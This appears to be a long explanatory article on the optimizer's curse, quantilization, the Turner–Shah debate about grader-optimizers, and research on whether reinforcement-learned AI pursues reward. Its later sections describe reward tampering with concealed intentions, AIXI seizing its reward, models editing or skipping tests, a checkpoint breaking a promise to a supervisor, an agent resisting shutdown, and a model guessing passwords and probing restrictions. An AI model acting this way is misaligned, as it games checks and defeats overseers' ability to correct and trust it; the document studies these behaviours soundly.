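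Penalising every unusual answer is wasteful if the scores are reliable. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) therefore estimates the shape of the top of the score distribution for each question and uses it to decide how cautious to be. This estimate is noisy because it relies on only a few of the highest scores. Scores alone also may not contain enough information. In Gui and colleagues' data, a simple measure of how far the top scores spread out did not predict where harder selection would do harm. Checking whether the top-scoring answers were correct predicted it very well, as did the reward model's ordinary rank accuracy, but both require an answer key.

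A user who has an answer key for some of the questions can also limit n. Gui and colleagues used half of the questions to choose a limit for each combination of task and reward model, then tested it on the other half. These limits raised the share of correct answers by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad cases, but by less than one point across all 65.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a "quantilizer", an agent that avoids taking the top-scoring plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the motivation with the example of a system that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether this causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those people usually follow. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top share q, in proportion to how common each plan is in the base distribution.

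A quantilizer never chooses a plan more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If one ordinary plan in a million would cause a disaster, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% will cause a disaster in at most one in 10,000 choices. This holds whatever is wrong with the evaluator. The table shows the effect of quantilization in the earlier example, where one plan in 10,000 triggers a flaw and scores 30.

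| Share q | Chance of picking a flawed plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| Top 1% | 1% | 3.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 4.3 |
| Top 0.01% | 100% | 0 |

These figures do not get worse when the agent searches more plans, whereas an agent that took the top-scoring plan out of 100,000 would get about 0. Limiting how strongly the agent selects protects it, and a small search provides a similar limit. Taking the top-scoring of n plans never makes a plan more than n times as likely as it was originally. In this example, taking the top-scoring of 1,000 plans yields 4.1, close to the 4.3 from the top 0.1%.

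Khalaf and colleagues test another way of softening the choice, in which the agent picks each of the n answers with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). With the right λ, this kept true quality near its peak in their experiments, but they needed samples of the true reward to find that λ. Ortega and colleagues' bounded agent follows the same formula if all the answers start out equally likely.

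Quantilization does worse than choosing the top-scoring plan when the evaluator is sound. Without the flaw, the best-scoring of 100,000 plans would be worth 6.2 on average, while a random pick from the top 1% would be worth less than 4. A quantilizer is designed not to maximise expected utility, so nobody can infer that it will carry out the best plan.

A quantilizer's safety also depends on the base distribution. If harmful plans are common there, limiting the selection does not help much. The guarantee weakens if the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With ten steps and q = 10% at each, a particular sequence of steps could become up to ten billion times as likely as in the base distribution. To avoid this, the agent would need to rank and sample whole plans, which is much harder. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought,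 a research organisation.

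## Whether a planner that knows its evaluator errs would still take the top-scoring plan

Designers build remedies such as pessimistic scoring and quantilization into an agent, but an agent that can reason about its own thinking might not need them. If it knows that its evaluator makes mistakes, and that a wide search for high scores tends to find those mistakes, it could decide to search differently or to doubt the highest scores. AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a capable agent would do so. His critics replied that some agents would have no reason to, and that others could do it perfectly and still carry out plans their designers would consider disastrous.

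### Turner's argument

Turner's usual example is an AI system that is supposed to produce diamonds. His argument has five steps:

1. Any evaluator that an agent could really have gives some bad plans a far higher score than they deserve.
2. A search through all possible plans for the highest score will find those plans.
3. An agent that wants diamonds and can think about its own thinking will foresee this.
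4. It will therefore expect few diamonds from such a search.
5. So it will not run the search. It will consider a narrower range of plans and distrust extraordinary scores.

The first step relies partly on the number of plans. An agent that can choose from ten acts each time it acts has 10 billion plans of ten acts and 10²⁰ plans of twenty. The evaluator would have to judge all of them well enough that no bad plan outscored the best good one. A plan that gets a very high score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator is called an adversarial input.

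Turner thinks that even an extremely careful evaluator would have such flaws. He imagines enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would produce. Human minds have weaknesses, so he expects some long sequence of actions would impair the judges' thinking and lead them to report an enormous number. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, replied that as a judge he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI assistants, and would refuse to look at the plan if he still felt unsure. Turner answered that this would fail unless the whole procedure was secure against every possible plan. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent.

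He grants one exception, which Evan Hubinger raised with him. An evaluator that gives 1 to one exactly specified plan and 0 to every other plan has no flaw to exploit. But it is useful only to designers who already know which plan they want.

The third and fourth steps treat thinking as something the agent chooses, as in Russell and Wefald's theory of metareasoning. Turner gives an example in which studying an adversarial plan closely has a value of −1, although the plan would get the highest score the evaluator can produce. An agent that chooses what to think about based on how many diamonds it expects to result would never study that plan, so it would never see the score.

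A commenter who agreed with Turner made the same point by imagining a program that lists all plans and takes the one with the top score. The program predicts what would happen if the agent carried out each plan, but not what would happen if the agent chose its plans by this method. An agent that predicted the results of using the method would abandon it.

In the earlier example of a flaw that affects one plan in 10,000, searching 1,000 plans gave better results than searching 100,000. If an agent knew this but couldn't recognise a flawed plan, it would choose the smaller search. It would still be maximising expected utility, but over ways of searching.

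### Value-child and evaluation-child

Turner illustrates the kind of agent he has in mind with a story about a mother who wants her son to do well at school and can choose between two sons. Value-child cares about working hard and behaving well. Evaluation-child cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, and each day he picks the plan that gets the highest rating from his mental model of her.

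At first, both boys work hard. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother is attracted to the gym teacher and that she unknowingly gives slightly inflated ratings to plans that involve being near him. The boy starts to work a little less and spend more time near the gym. When he is older and much more intelligent, he works out exactly how she rates plans. He finds that if he writes a strange string of symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, his model of her gives a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child has no reason to spend time near the gym teacher or write the symbols, because neither would make him work harder.

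Turner calls an agent like evaluation-child a "grader-optimizer", meaning that its main or only aim is a high output from an evaluator. An agent can use an evaluator without being a grader-optimizer. For example, someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer, but he would be if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan he would rate as most fun.

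A grader-optimizer also doesn't have to tamper with anything physical. For example, an agent could aim for the plan that Albert Einstein would have rated most highly, even though Einstein is dead and nobody can influence him.

Value-child also manages his own thinking. When his friends start talking about a video game before school, he predicts that he will daydream about it in mathematics class if he stays, so he makes an excuse and walks away. Turner expects an agent that wants diamonds to avoid adversarial plans in much the same way. He describes the story as speculative, and it shows only that such a mind is conceivable. People do, however, avoid situations they expect to distort their judgement.

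### Rejecting a score of 1,000

Suppose an agent is choosing between two plans. An honest plan scores 100 and would yield 100 diamonds. A second plan scores 1,000, but 99% of scores that high are errors, and the plans behind them yield nothing. The other 1% are accurate. The second plan therefore has an expected yield of

0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10 diamonds

The agent's choice depends on whether its utility is the number of diamonds or the score.

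| Agent's utility | Honest plan | Second plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of diamonds | 100 | 10 | Honest plan |
| Score | 100 | 1,000 | Second plan |

Both agents carry out the plan with the highest expected utility by their own utility functions, so the inference holds for both. But the first agent won't necessarily take the plan its evaluator ranks highest, because the evaluator can err and another plan may have higher expected utility.

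The two agents would also put different values on a test that shows whether the score of 1,000 is accurate. With the test, the agent that wants diamonds could expect

0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 100 = 109 diamonds

so it would give up as many as 9 diamonds for the test. The agent that wants a high score would give up nothing, because the second plan scores 1,000 whatever the test shows. An observer could use this difference to tell the agents apart before either carries out a plan.

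To avoid the second plan, the agent needs to know roughly how often scores of 1,000 are wrong, not just that its evaluator errs. The plan is worth taking if its score has more than a 10% chance of being accurate. An agent that wants diamonds and puts this chance at 20% believes that four out of five such scores are false, but it still values the top-scoring plan at 200 diamonds and takes it. On average, it will get only 10.

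Turner also makes a stronger claim, which the example does not depend on. He thinks of values as many small influences on decisions, each of which operates in certain situations. A man who values candy may reach for it when he sees it, plan how to get some when he is hungry, and salivate when he hears the word. None of these influences has to assign a number to every plan, so Turner considers it a "type error" to speak of maximising them. If he is right, agents with such values do not maximise a fixed utility, and the inference does not apply to them. But an agent that does have a fixed utility over diamonds, and knows how often its evaluator errs, will still reject the second plan.

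### An agent with nothing to correct

Rohin Shah objects to the third step of the argument because an agent can regard its evaluator as mistaken only if it has some other way to judge plans. Without one, it simply pursues high scores. Shah's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the reward it receives. AIXI would do no better by its own standards if it ignored that reward.

He says the same about Bill, a man in one of Turner's examples who wants only to believe that he has diamonds and studies neuroscience to learn how to fool himself. Bill is not making a mistake, though his goal may be strange. He might even take precautions, such as checking that putting electrodes in his brain wouldn't turn him into someone else.

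One of Turner's defenders conceded the point about agents without a second-order view. The defender had assumed an agent whose evaluator first predicts a plan's consequences and then scores them. Such an agent can find out that a prediction was wrong, even if it treats the scoring of outcomes as correct by definition.

Vivek Hebbar suggested a more general standard, in which the agent is loyal to an ideal utility function and its evaluator is an attempt to approximate that function. The evaluator would then give the plan "search widely and take the top score" a poor rating, because it can predict that the search would turn up plans that it overrates. Another commenter objected that he did not know what his own ideal utility function was. He believed he was vulnerable to adversarial inputs because he had done things he later regretted and had seen other people do crazy things. Turner doesn't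 think an ideal function is necessary either, since he believes an agent's ordinary values can guide it in improving its judgement.

A simpler standard is hindsight. If someone persuades a man that he will like coffee and he finds it disgusting, he can be more sceptical next time. But hindsight can correct only the errors that an agent survives and notices. It would not help against a plan that permanently changed the agent's judgement, which is the kind of plan that worries Turner most.

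In the diamond case, the agent's utility is the standard for judging scores, because a score is wrong if it differs from the number of diamonds the plan can be expected to yield. Shah's objection therefore limits Turner's argument to agents that want something other than the score.

It is harder to tell which real programs are grader-optimizers. Turner sketched a program for an agent that seeks diamonds. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five modifications at a time, and adopts the first one that raises the predicted number of diamonds. It stops when it finds no further improvement. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary planner searching for a high output from its evaluator, and asked why it was not a grader-optimizer. Turner replied that the program evaluates diamonds, whereas a grader-optimizer would evaluate how far a plan satisfied the evaluator. Shah still could not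 find a definition that separated the two.

The sketch supports Shah's doubt. If one of the modifications got a false score of 1,000, the program would adopt it, because nothing in it discounts suspicious scores. Turner acknowledges that the sketch leaves a lot out, and the agent's distrust of its own evaluator would have to be in one of the missing parts.

### Errors and discoveries

Shah's other main objection is that the process that gives agents their goals can also go wrong. Instead of value-child, the mother might produce a boy who values difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a trainer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward the system for producing them. Or the system might learn to want pretty, transparent rocks, and fill the universe with quartz. Such an agent could predict its own errors very well,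 but its designers would be no happier with its plans than with evaluation-child's.

Turner replies that an agent's goal doesn't have to match the intended one exactly. Suppose two people are fanatical about diamonds, but one prefers pink diamonds and the other white. Turner expects that both would produce diamonds if they became superintelligent, while an agent that wanted high evaluations of its diamond plans would not. He adds that a man who stopped salivating at the word "candy" would still value candy. Shah agrees that losing one small part of a value may do no harm, but he worries about values that point at the wrong thing.

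In a related discussion, another critic imagined imitation diamonds that are much easier to make than real ones and that the agent's evaluator counts as diamonds. Suppose the same effort could produce either 100 real diamonds or 1,000 imitations. If the agent's utility counts only real diamonds, the imitations are worth 0, and the agent will avoid them once it learns the difference. But if its utility counts both, the imitations are worth 1,000, compared with 100 for the real diamonds. The designers would call choosing the imitations an error, but the agent would have found a plan that its utility ranks higher, and it would find nothing to correct by examining its evaluator.

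The critic compared this to someone who cares about saving lives and thinks of freezing people's heads so that they can later live in a computer simulation. Natural selection gave people such concerns, and the idea has nothing to do with spreading genes. But the person would see it as a clever way to save lives and would have no reason to reject it as a flaw in his values.

A defender of Turner's view replied that the agent would probably never think of making imitations. If it learned its goal from real diamonds, it would study geology or ask jewellers, which would lead it to real diamonds because imitations are made differently. To find the imitations, it would have to look for loopholes in its own concept of a diamond. The critic answered that an agent at least as intelligent as a human would think of imitations anyway. Even if the defender is right, the reply concerns only which plans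 the agent considers. If the agent does consider the imitation plan, and its utility counts imitations, it will prefer that plan.

Turner says that a difference in goals is not a case of the optimizer's curse. If a child likes mocha and the parent likes latte, the child is not searching for errors in the parent's taste. This correctly describes the agent, which carries out the best plan by its own utility. But it doesn't help designers who expected real diamonds because they thought of the agent's utility as "diamonds".

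The dispute about which kind of agent to build was not resolved. The defender who had conceded Shah's first objection argued that designers must instil the intended goal in either kind of agent, but that a grader-optimizer also needs an evaluator that no plan the agent can think of would fool. Shah replied that both difficulties come from the problem of judging a system's plans accurately, because trainers who cannot do that will reward the wrong plans and instil the wrong goal. The defender eventually agreed that it was not obvious which design was more promising, but still favoured agents that aim for the outcome itself. Shah said that if he had to choose, he would use a grader-optimizer for tasks where people do not yet know what they want.

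### Selection without intent

Turner's contrast depends partly on motive, since evaluation-child looks for his mother's mistakes and value-child does not. But a wide search can select for errors even if the agent doesn't want to find them, as in the example of the flawed evaluator.

The commenter tailcalled described how this might happen to value-child. The boy reads popular neuroscience and learns that brain surgery can treat various conditions. He concludes that an operation would make him more hardworking, asks a friend to perform it, and dies. Turner agreed that this could happen and that it would be an upward error. He claims only that agents like value-child do not deliberately look for such errors, which should make them rarer and less extreme.

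Dai asked whether such an agent isn't still maximising over all the plans it has not ruled out. Turner replied that he usually considers at most three plans himself, and that most of the work goes into generating them. Shah does not think that considering only a few plans is protection in itself, because those few are not a random sample. Suppose an agent's habits of thought select the three most promising ideas out of 30,000, using the same flawed standard as its evaluator. Those three are then about as likely to include one that the evaluator seriously overrates as the top three plans from an explicit search of 30,000.

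As evidence, Dai noted that people often fall for scams or join cults even though they search in the restrained way Turner describes. Turner said that in most of these cases somebody else had shaped the idea to win people over. Dai answered that many crazy religions and ideologies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions. This led Turner to think that dangerous ideas were more common than he had assumed. Dai then argued that an AI system as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as a society does, and so might encounter as many dangerous ideas. Turner had asked how large the risk was, but neither put a number on it.

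Dai also compared the agent to charitable funders, who receive many proposals, some written to exploit the funders' weaknesses. The funders try to become better judges, and nobody tells them to stop looking for the best proposal. Turner accepted that this makes sense in a world that already contains people competing for money and status. But he said that anyone designing such a system from scratch would be foolish to fill it with applicants whose only aim was a high rating.

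### Would a restrained agent lose?

Dai had another reason to be interested in agents that search for the maximum. He expected an AI system that does not do this to lose to another developer's system that does in a fair competition, such as an economic one in which both start with equal resources. He therefore hoped that alignment would not require giving up the search.

Turner thought this was backwards, because an agent that searches every plan spends effort finding plans that fool its evaluator, and then more effort strengthening the evaluator against them. He thought an agent really trying to win would not waste resources this way. Another commenter asked why the extra good plans found in a wider search would not make up for the waste. Turner replied that a restrained agent can also search widely, as long as it keeps to plans that make sense.

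The example in which a flaw affects one plan in 10,000 shows when each of them is right. The table gives the average true value of the chosen plan, assuming that searching uses no time or resources.

| Agent's method | Sound evaluator | Flawed evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top score out of 1,000 plans | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Take the top score out of 100,000 plans | 6.2 | about 0 |
| Discard impossibly high scores, then take the top score out of 100,000 plans | 6.2 | 6.2 |

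An agent that searches widely and trusts every score does better than one that searches less if the evaluator is sound, as Dai expected, but worse if the evaluator is flawed. An agent that can recognise the false scores does at least as well as either of them in both cases. So a narrow search is better only for an agent that cannot tell which scores are false, or for one whose searching uses too many resources.

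Another commenter argued that practical planners should not simply take the top-scoring plan. Because their estimates are uncertain, they should choose at random, with better-looking plans more likely to be chosen, as in Ortega and colleagues' formula. Dai replied that this makes little difference when the estimates are far apart. Suppose an AI system estimates that being shut down is 20 points worse than staying on, and both options start out equally likely. With α = 1, the formula gives it about a two-in-a-billion chance of accepting the shutdown. It would also almost certainly choose a plan with a false score of 1,000 over one with an honest score of 100.

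### How good the agent's own checks must be

The agent that wants diamonds knew how often scores of 1,000 were false. A real agent would have to estimate this with the same fallible mind that produced the scores. Suppose it can inspect a plan for signs of error, and that every plan with an accurate score passes the inspection. If only 1% of the false ones pass, the chance that a plan which passes has an accurate score is

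0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.50

The second plan is then worth about 500 diamonds, so the agent should take it. If 20% of the false ones pass, the chance is about 5% and the plan is worth about 48 diamonds, so the agent should choose the honest plan. The two plans are worth the same when about 9% of the false ones pass.

An agent can therefore have good reason to take a plan with an extraordinary score if its inspection is reliable enough. But the reliability of the inspection depends on how the agent found the plan. Suppose the agent keeps altering a false plan until a version passes, and each version has an independent 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of the first 500 versions passes is over 99%. Passing is then almost no evidence that the score is accurate, and the plan is again worth about 10.

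Turner uses similar reasoning against forbidding adversarial plans with a rule, since a planner that wants high scores will look for a plan that gets past any rule. He thinks an agent that wants diamonds is different, because it can predict that working to get past its own checks would not bring it any diamonds. But the agent would have to recognise when its search is getting past those checks, which may not be easy. An engineer who revises a design until a colleague finds no more faults may have removed the faults or only made them harder to see. Turner's sketched program also keeps modifying its plan as long as the evaluator's output improves. If that evaluator included a check for faults, the program could end up with a plan that passes only because the check cannot detect what is wrong with it.

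## Whether an AI trained on reward takes the plan with most reward

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system tries something, a person or a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the system to score higher. If the trained system maximised its reward, its best plan might be to take control of the scoring.

### The argument that a reward maximiser would seize its reward

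Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare such a system to a bear cub that does tricks for fish. Once the cub has grown into a grizzly, it can simply take the fish from the trainer's hands. Their argument about AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system trained by reinforcement learning acts to get as much total future reward as it can expect.
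2. The reward is a number in a computer's memory, and that computer is part of the world the system can act on.
3. Writing the highest possible number into that memory, and stopping anyone from undoing this, brings more reward than any other plan.
4. So a system that is capable enough to carry out this plan will do so.

Reward tampering means writing the reward number in memory directly. People would switch off a system they caught doing this, so the plan includes hiding its intentions until nobody can interfere. Bengio and colleagues grant that the system would presumably get no chance to tamper during training, so it would have to work out later that all its past rewards had come from a memory location. They argue that this conclusion would be correct, because the stored number did go up every time the system was rewarded.

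Premise 2 is plausible during training if the system can act freely on computers. After training, reward is often no longer calculated, so there is no number to overwrite. Bengio and colleagues reply that the system would keep acting for the rewards it anticipates even if they never come. But that is true only if the system pursues reward, so the reply relies on premise 1.

Premise 3 depends on the odds that tampering succeeds and on how far ahead the system counts reward. If honest work earns 60% of the maximum reward and failed tampering ends all reward, tampering has the higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time. A system that counted only the reward for its current task would gain nothing by securing its power supply for the next century.

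### AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser

Premise 1 is true by definition of AIXI, the theoretical agent in Shah's objection to Turner. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. AIXI doesn't know what kind of world it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could describe. It gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions, and follows the plan with the highest weighted average of expected reward:

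AIXI's plan = the π that maximises Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

Here π is a plan, ν is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν, so each extra bit halves the weight of ν. V(π, ν) is the expected total reward from following π in ν, usually with later rewards counting for less.

A simplified example shows how AIXI might come to tamper with its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. In the first, reward depends on doing the task. In the second, reward is whatever number is in a certain memory location. The second takes two more bits to describe, so it gets a quarter of the weight, which gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2. Doing the task yields a reward of 0.6 per step under either hypothesis. Overwriting the memory location yields 1 per step if the second hypothesis is true and 0 otherwise.

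For a single step, overwriting is worth only 0.2. But AIXI has 1,000 steps ahead of it, and one attempt would show which hypothesis is true. If later rewards count in full and nobody intervenes, trying once is worth

0.8 × (999 × 0.6) + 0.2 × 1,000 ≈ 680

while honest work throughout is worth 600. AIXI therefore tries it, for the same reason that the agent with two slot machines tried the unknown arm.

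Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K(ν) for every environment or determine which of the infinitely many candidate descriptions will go on producing predictions forever. Even close approximations to AIXI are computable only "in the limit", which means that a program can keep revising its answer until it is right, but may never be able to verify that it is right.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the total reward in AIXI's formula with any continuous utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. A utility function is continuous if the range of utilities still possible shrinks towards zero as the history gets longer. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best plan exists for any such function.

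Without continuity, there may be no best plan. In one example, the reward for first pressing a button at step t is 1 − 1/t, so waiting one more step always earns more, as with the earlier menu of whole numbers. If rewards counted half as much with each step of delay, the best plan would be to press at step 2.

The new utilities must also assign a value to a history when a hypothesis stops making predictions partway through. The usual reading is that the agent has died. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could instead mean that the agent does not know what comes next. The choice of reading can change which plan is best. In another of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. The weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking the safe action is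 worth 1. Always taking the risky one is worth 2/3 if the end of the predictions means death. If it means ignorance, and the agent assumes it will then get the environment's lowest possible reward, which is 1, always taking the risky action is worth 4/3.

An AIXI with one of these utilities need not value reward, but its utility still depends on what it observes. If it valued seeing diamonds through a camera, it could get high utility by putting a picture of diamonds in front of the lens.

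### What reward does to a neural network

Real systems are not built like AIXI. In policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, a neural network assigns a probability to each possible act in each situation. It acts, a grader scores the result, and the training procedure changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = η × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

R is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. The last term is the direction of change that most increases the log-probability of the act a that the network took in situation s, and η sets the step size. If a cleaning robot averages 0.4 and gets 1 for putting a can in the bin, the procedure strengthens whatever led to that act, with a weight of 0.6. If the robot gets 0 instead, the weight is −0.4 and the act becomes less likely.

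The reward appears in this formula only as a multiplier. The network does not have to receive it as an input, predict it or represent it. Turner made this point in 2022 under the slogan "reward is not the optimization target". In his account, reward strengthens the computations that preceded it. If the robot was recognising litter and steering towards the bin, training strengthens those computations.

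Suppose the robot later learns that a person gives the reward by pressing a button. Turner asks why the robot would seize the button, since it has never acted in order to get the button pressed. A robot that cared about clearing litter could also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead. It would then clear less litter, so it would have a reason to leave the button alone.

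Turner limited the claim to methods like this one and agreed that AIXI would seize its reward. He also accepted that a trained system might come to value reward to some extent, as some people do. He was arguing against the view that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition, a view he has since attributed to Bengio. If Turner is right, premise 1 is an empirical claim about what a particular training run produces.

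### Why training may still favour systems that pursue reward

Training selects for high reward, but Turner argued that this need not favour systems that aim for it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people do not in general try to pass on as many as possible. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably accompanies it. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches the bin, and the bin is the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

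*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, notes that several different motives would lead to highly rewarded behaviour, including a desire for reward itself. *Physics of RL* describes reward-seeking as always fit under reinforcement learning, because it leads to whatever behaviour the grader rewards. A motive such as clearing litter does well only where the grader rewards clearing litter.

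Suppose a grader makes mistakes on some tasks, so that a system that tries to do the task properly is rewarded 90% of the time and one that tries to get reward is rewarded 95% of the time. In a simple model where each round of training multiplies a motive's share in proportion to its average reward, the odds in favour of reward-seeking rise by about 5.6% per round. Reward-seeking would grow from a 1% share to about 69% after 100 rounds. With a perfect grader, both motives would be rewarded equally and their shares would not change.

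The model leaves out a third possibility, that a system could learn a fixed trick that works on exactly the tasks where the grader errs. It would then earn as much reward as the reward-seeker without having any concept of reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible make various related motives plausible too. These motives may be impossible to tell apart during training, but *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that they can lead to radically different behaviour afterwards. That paper also acknowledges that the model omits the effect of a system reflecting on its own motives.

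Another critic pointed out that a simple training method that does no planning can still produce a network that learns and plans, and that such a network might pursue reward. Turner has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that thoughts about reward would come too late in training to become a system's main motive. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may have such thoughts from the start, and training can strengthen them. He now considers reward maximisers more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one.

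### Plans that training does not reach

Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the plan with the most reward, but they typically require the system to try every action in every situation over and over. Turner observes that a real system that tried everything at least once would soon destroy itself, so developers do not train systems that way.

A policy-gradient procedure can strengthen only actions the network takes. If the network has a one-in-a-billion chance of tampering in each episode, the chance that it tampers at all in a million episodes is about 0.1%. The size of the reward for tampering makes no difference until the network first tampers.

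Finding a better plan occasionally may not be enough either. Imagine a tampering plan with two steps, preparing and triggering, which the network takes with independent probabilities x and y. Doing both brings a reward of 10, doing neither brings 1 for honest work, and doing only one brings 0. The expected reward is

(1 − x)(1 − y) + 10xy

Raising x increases the average reward only if y is above 1/11, or about 9%, and raising y increases it only if x is above 1/11. If both probabilities start at 5%, the network will carry out the whole plan about once in 400 episodes and get 10 each time. But preparing usually earns nothing, so on average training makes both steps rarer. The network settles on honest work, which earns 1, although the plan would earn 10. Honest work is a local optimum, meaning that no small change to the policy increases the average reward.

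These obstacles limit what training can strengthen directly. But Bengio and colleagues fear that a system already pursuing reward will think of a plan it has never tried, just as a grizzly could see that it can take fish without having practised, and the obstacles do not prevent that.

### Exploiting a flaw or pursuing reward

Models often exploit flaws in their tasks. A model might get a program through its tests by marking the hard ones to be skipped. This is usually called reward hacking, but it does not show that reward is the model's goal. The model might skip tests out of habit, even where nobody was checking, whereas a model that skipped them for the reward would stop if it learned that the tests no longer affected its reward.

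A model's written reasoning is not decisive either. Turner lists several explanations for a sentence such as "to get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating stories about AI, treating reward as a means to something else, or valuing it for its own sake.

Training a model to cheat on one task can affect its behaviour on others, but the effects vary. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning. Both this model and a comparison model scored 0% on the study's main test of harmful behaviour. But on a separate test of deception about tool use, the cheating model became more deceptive as training went on, while the comparison model became less deceptive.

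### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The best evidence on motives comes from an experiment that changed models' beliefs about what earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that served users would follow the users' preference in both cases, and a reward-seeker would follow the grader's.

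The design requires the grader and users to have conflicting preferences. When Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference at a time in early trials, models inferred that the others probably wanted the same thing. Putting the information in documents rather than in the prompt also helped, because models sometimes treat a prompt that describes a grader's preference as a test.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison. The main exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. This may be because the original model already favoured the grader.

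They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The models' behaviour changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the two preferences were swapped. The table shows such shifts in percentage points.

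| Model | Choice measured | Shift towards the grader's supposed preference |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early checkpoint | Breaking the promise | 16 |
| o3, late checkpoint | Breaking the promise | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, original | A neutral point of coding style | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained to hack | The same point of style | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, original | The same point of style | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, trained to hack | The same point of style | 15 |

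Redwood Research had trained the two hacking models by rewarding them whenever their code passed its tests, and they learned to edit the tests. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests. So these models had learned something broader than a single exploit, although the effect was much weaker in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader's verdict, but weaker evidence about today's products. The o3 results come from one training run of an older model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was unclear on some of them. The 87% was also close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it had read any documents, so most of the shift came from the copy that became more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The method also cannot distinguish a model that pursues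 reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means to something else.

### Anthropic's reports on its own training runs

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), a report on how the company tested the models, examines how often a closely related model was thinking about its grader during training. Researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript and used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into short descriptions. These descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, so the researchers compared the results with those of a second method.

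In some coding environments, the model often represented the fact that it would be graded, usually without mentioning it. Most of the time this seemed to be a passive belief. Less often, and almost entirely in environments that Anthropic had classed as easy to exploit, the descriptions suggested that the model was tailoring its work to the grader. Both kinds became more common during training, but were much rarer when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work.

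The researchers also suppressed these representations of the grader. The model's reward fell, so the representations had been helping it score. The changes were mostly in presentation, with the model less often flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, for example. The content of its solutions stayed largely the same, and the researchers saw no marked increase in harmful behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes an exploit that spread from one setting to others. A few training tasks showed the model a login screen but gave it no password, and it earned reward by guessing one. When Anthropic tested it in new environments that had not rewarded guessing, it guessed passwords in every trial and tried more serious ways around the restrictions in about 20% of them. On a separate set of new tasks designed to reveal other kinds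 of hacking, the rate was about 15%. Anthropic found that around half of its computer-use environments had rewarded hacking or left room for it, and removed them from future training.

These results show that a habit can carry over to new tasks, but not that the model was seeking reward. A model whose only goal was to finish the user's task would also have a reason to guess the password. Every other Claude model that Anthropic tested guessed it too, so this training run may not have created the habit.

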